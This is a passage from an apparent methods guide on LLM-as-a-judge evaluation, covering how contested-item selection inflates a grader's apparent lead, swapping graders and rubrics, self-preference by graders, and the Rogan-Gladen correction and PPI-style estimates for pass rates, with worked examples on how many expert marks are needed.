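On the most contested messages, in the first row of the table, GPT-4's apparent lead over people shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 and is no longer statistically significant. The table also shows that GPT-4 did much worse than a person on messages that all six people marked the same, a weakness that is not visible in the overall figure.

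Even a comparison with a held-out person can mislead on contested items. If items are selected because three people disagreed on them, each of the three will agree poorly with the others, but a grader outside the group isn't affected in this way. On contested items in a set of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43. The researchers then put a person in the grader's place and selected contested items using only the other two people's disagreement. That person had a similar lead, 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore came from how the items were selected and isn't evidence of better judgment.

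Newer graders did not clearly improve on the older ones. Over all items and on every criterion, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with the median less than a held-out person did. Two multi-agent graders did about as well as a person on code readability but mostly did worse on the other tasks.

He and colleagues recommend publishing every person's marks, reporting contested items separately and keeping human review for those items. For questions of fact, the developer should also look up the answer, because an expert in the minority may be right.

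### Swapping the rubric writer and the grader

Swapping the grader is easy, and many studies do it. Patel and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini each grade the three main answerers on all 615 questions. All three graders produced the same overall ranking, although they ranked the answerers identically on only 35% of individual questions. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models tutor students with challenging behaviour, three graders ranked 11 models almost identically (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97).

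These results make it unlikely that one grader's bias decided the rankings, but both studies kept their rubrics fixed. Measuring how much the rubric matters requires changing the rubric writer too, as RubricBench did with human-written criteria. The three-way experiment described earlier is needed to tell whether higher scores come from the rubric writer's influence or from better answers.

Changing the grader can also overturn a result. Mohammadi had two models answer three-part questions from reference material that covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5, grading both models, judged that it had handled 54% of parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B 44%, a difference of 10 points (95% interval 1 to 19). When Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the same responses, the figures were 30% and 32%. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient with both models, and the study was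 too small to distinguish between these explanations.

If a grader's scores don't change when the rubric is swapped, the grader may not be using the rubric. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had seven models grade university-level proofs by five other models with two rubrics, one of which penalised methods too advanced for the course. The scores followed a similar pattern under both, which suggests that the graders relied on their own standards. Before relying on a rubric swap, a developer could reverse the criteria to check whether the grader's scores respond to the rubric at all.

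*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, describes two useful checks for panels of model graders. The first compares each grader's ranking with that of the remaining graders and counts the ranking as stable if the correlation is at least 0.9, a threshold chosen in advance. The second removes the grader made by a model's own company and checks whether that model's rank drops.

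### Results by family and by type of criterion

A single agreement figure can hide the criteria that a grader handles badly. Mohammadi marked 30 question parts blind and agreed with the grader on 28. Both disagreements involved answers that were right but added an unsupported claim, so Mohammadi created a separate verdict for such answers. In the next round, which used new responses, agreement fell to 18 of 30. The graders and Mohammadi could easily tell an answered part from an unanswered one but struggled to spot subtle exaggerations, such as "most programmes require 6.5" becoming "the score needed is 6.5".

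Mohammadi, the expert, attributed five of the 12 disagreements in that second round to his own labelling errors, three to clear mistakes by the grader and four to borderline cases. He recommends repeating the blind check whenever the rubric or the grader changes, because an agreement figure applies only to the version it was measured on.

The developer should also estimate the grader's error rates separately for each answerer, or at least for models related to the grader and for unrelated models, because the interpretation of a pass rate depends on them.

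### Correcting a pass rate

For a grader that gives pass-or-fail verdicts, sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. Comparing the grader's verdicts with experts' blind marks on a sample of answers gives estimates of both.

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, the observed pass rate combines good answers that the grader rightly passes with bad ones that it misses:

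observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose models A and B both have an observed pass rate of 80%, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both. The grader catches 60% of A's failures but only 45% of B's, because it is related to B and shares some of its errors. The formula gives a true pass rate of 0.40/0.55, or 73%, for A and 0.25/0.40, or 63%, for B. The table shows why, using 1,000 answers from each model.

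| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 727 | 625 |
| Good answers that pass | 691 | 594 |
| Bad answers | 273 | 375 |
| Bad answers that pass | 109 | 206 |
| Total passes | 800 | 800 |

The two models appear tied but are 10 points apart. If the developer had measured specificity only on A's answers and used that value for both models, the corrected scores would still be tied, at 73%.

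*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. The study used multiple-choice questions with an official key, so the true scores were known. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as grader, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and the correction made the resulting error larger.

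The correction also fails when the grader can barely tell good answers from bad ones. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader passes good and bad answers equally often and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of software agents that handle transactions, points out that if a grader misses most failures, a reported failure rate of zero can't set any limit on the true rate without human data.

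The formula is more reliable when the grader is accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 61/70 (0.87) and its specificity 91/94 (0.97), so the formula changes the results much less. The researchers still had to assume that both rates, measured on 164 pairs of comments, held for all 65,704 pairs.

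### How many expert marks are enough

The error rates are estimates too. If experts have identified 60 of model A's failures and the grader caught 60% of them, its specificity for A could be between about 48% and 72%, which puts A's true pass rate between about 65% and 78%. With 60 failures from model B, B's true pass rate could be between about 45% and 71%. The 10-point gap between the models has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the developer can't yet say which is better. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 425 identified failures from each model.

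Only 27% of A's answers are bad, so experts would have to mark about 220 random answers to find 60 bad ones. They can't save time by marking only the answers that the grader failed, because the grader has by definition caught every bad answer in that group.

Once experts have marked 220 answers, the developer could also ignore the grader and report the experts' own pass rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the corrected score is more precise than the experts' pass rate. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help at all. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough for this, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

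A third option combines the two. It starts with the experts' pass rate on the sample and adjusts it if the grader found the sample easier or harder than the full set:

estimate = experts' rate on sample + λ × (grader's rate on full set − grader's rate on sample)

The multiplier λ is larger when the grader is more reliable. For model A, the best value is about 0.68. If experts pass 70% of the sample, and the grader passes 78% of the sample and 80% of the full set, the estimate is 70 + 0.68 × (80 − 78), or about 71.4%. A version of this method called PPI++, with separate expert marks for each answerer, was the most reliable that Fiedler tested. Its estimate of the biology difference had the right direction but was too large.

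The table shows the approximate 95% margins, in points, when experts mark 220 random answers from each model and the grader marks a much larger set.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Experts' marks alone | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Combined estimate | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With a grader this weak, the correction formula gets the least out of the experts' marks. But Lee and colleagues show that it lets the developer reuse old marks when the share of good answers changes, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's biology result shows that this assumption is risky when the answerer changes.

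Ranking models with close scores takes far more evidence than most evaluations have. On mathematics questions where Fiedler's two models were only 0.3 points apart, the raw grades put the worse model about 4 points ahead, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Even with the combined estimate, reducing the margin of error on the difference between A and B to 1 point would take nearly 12,000 expert marks per model. A developer with a few hundred should report models that are a point or two apart as tied.
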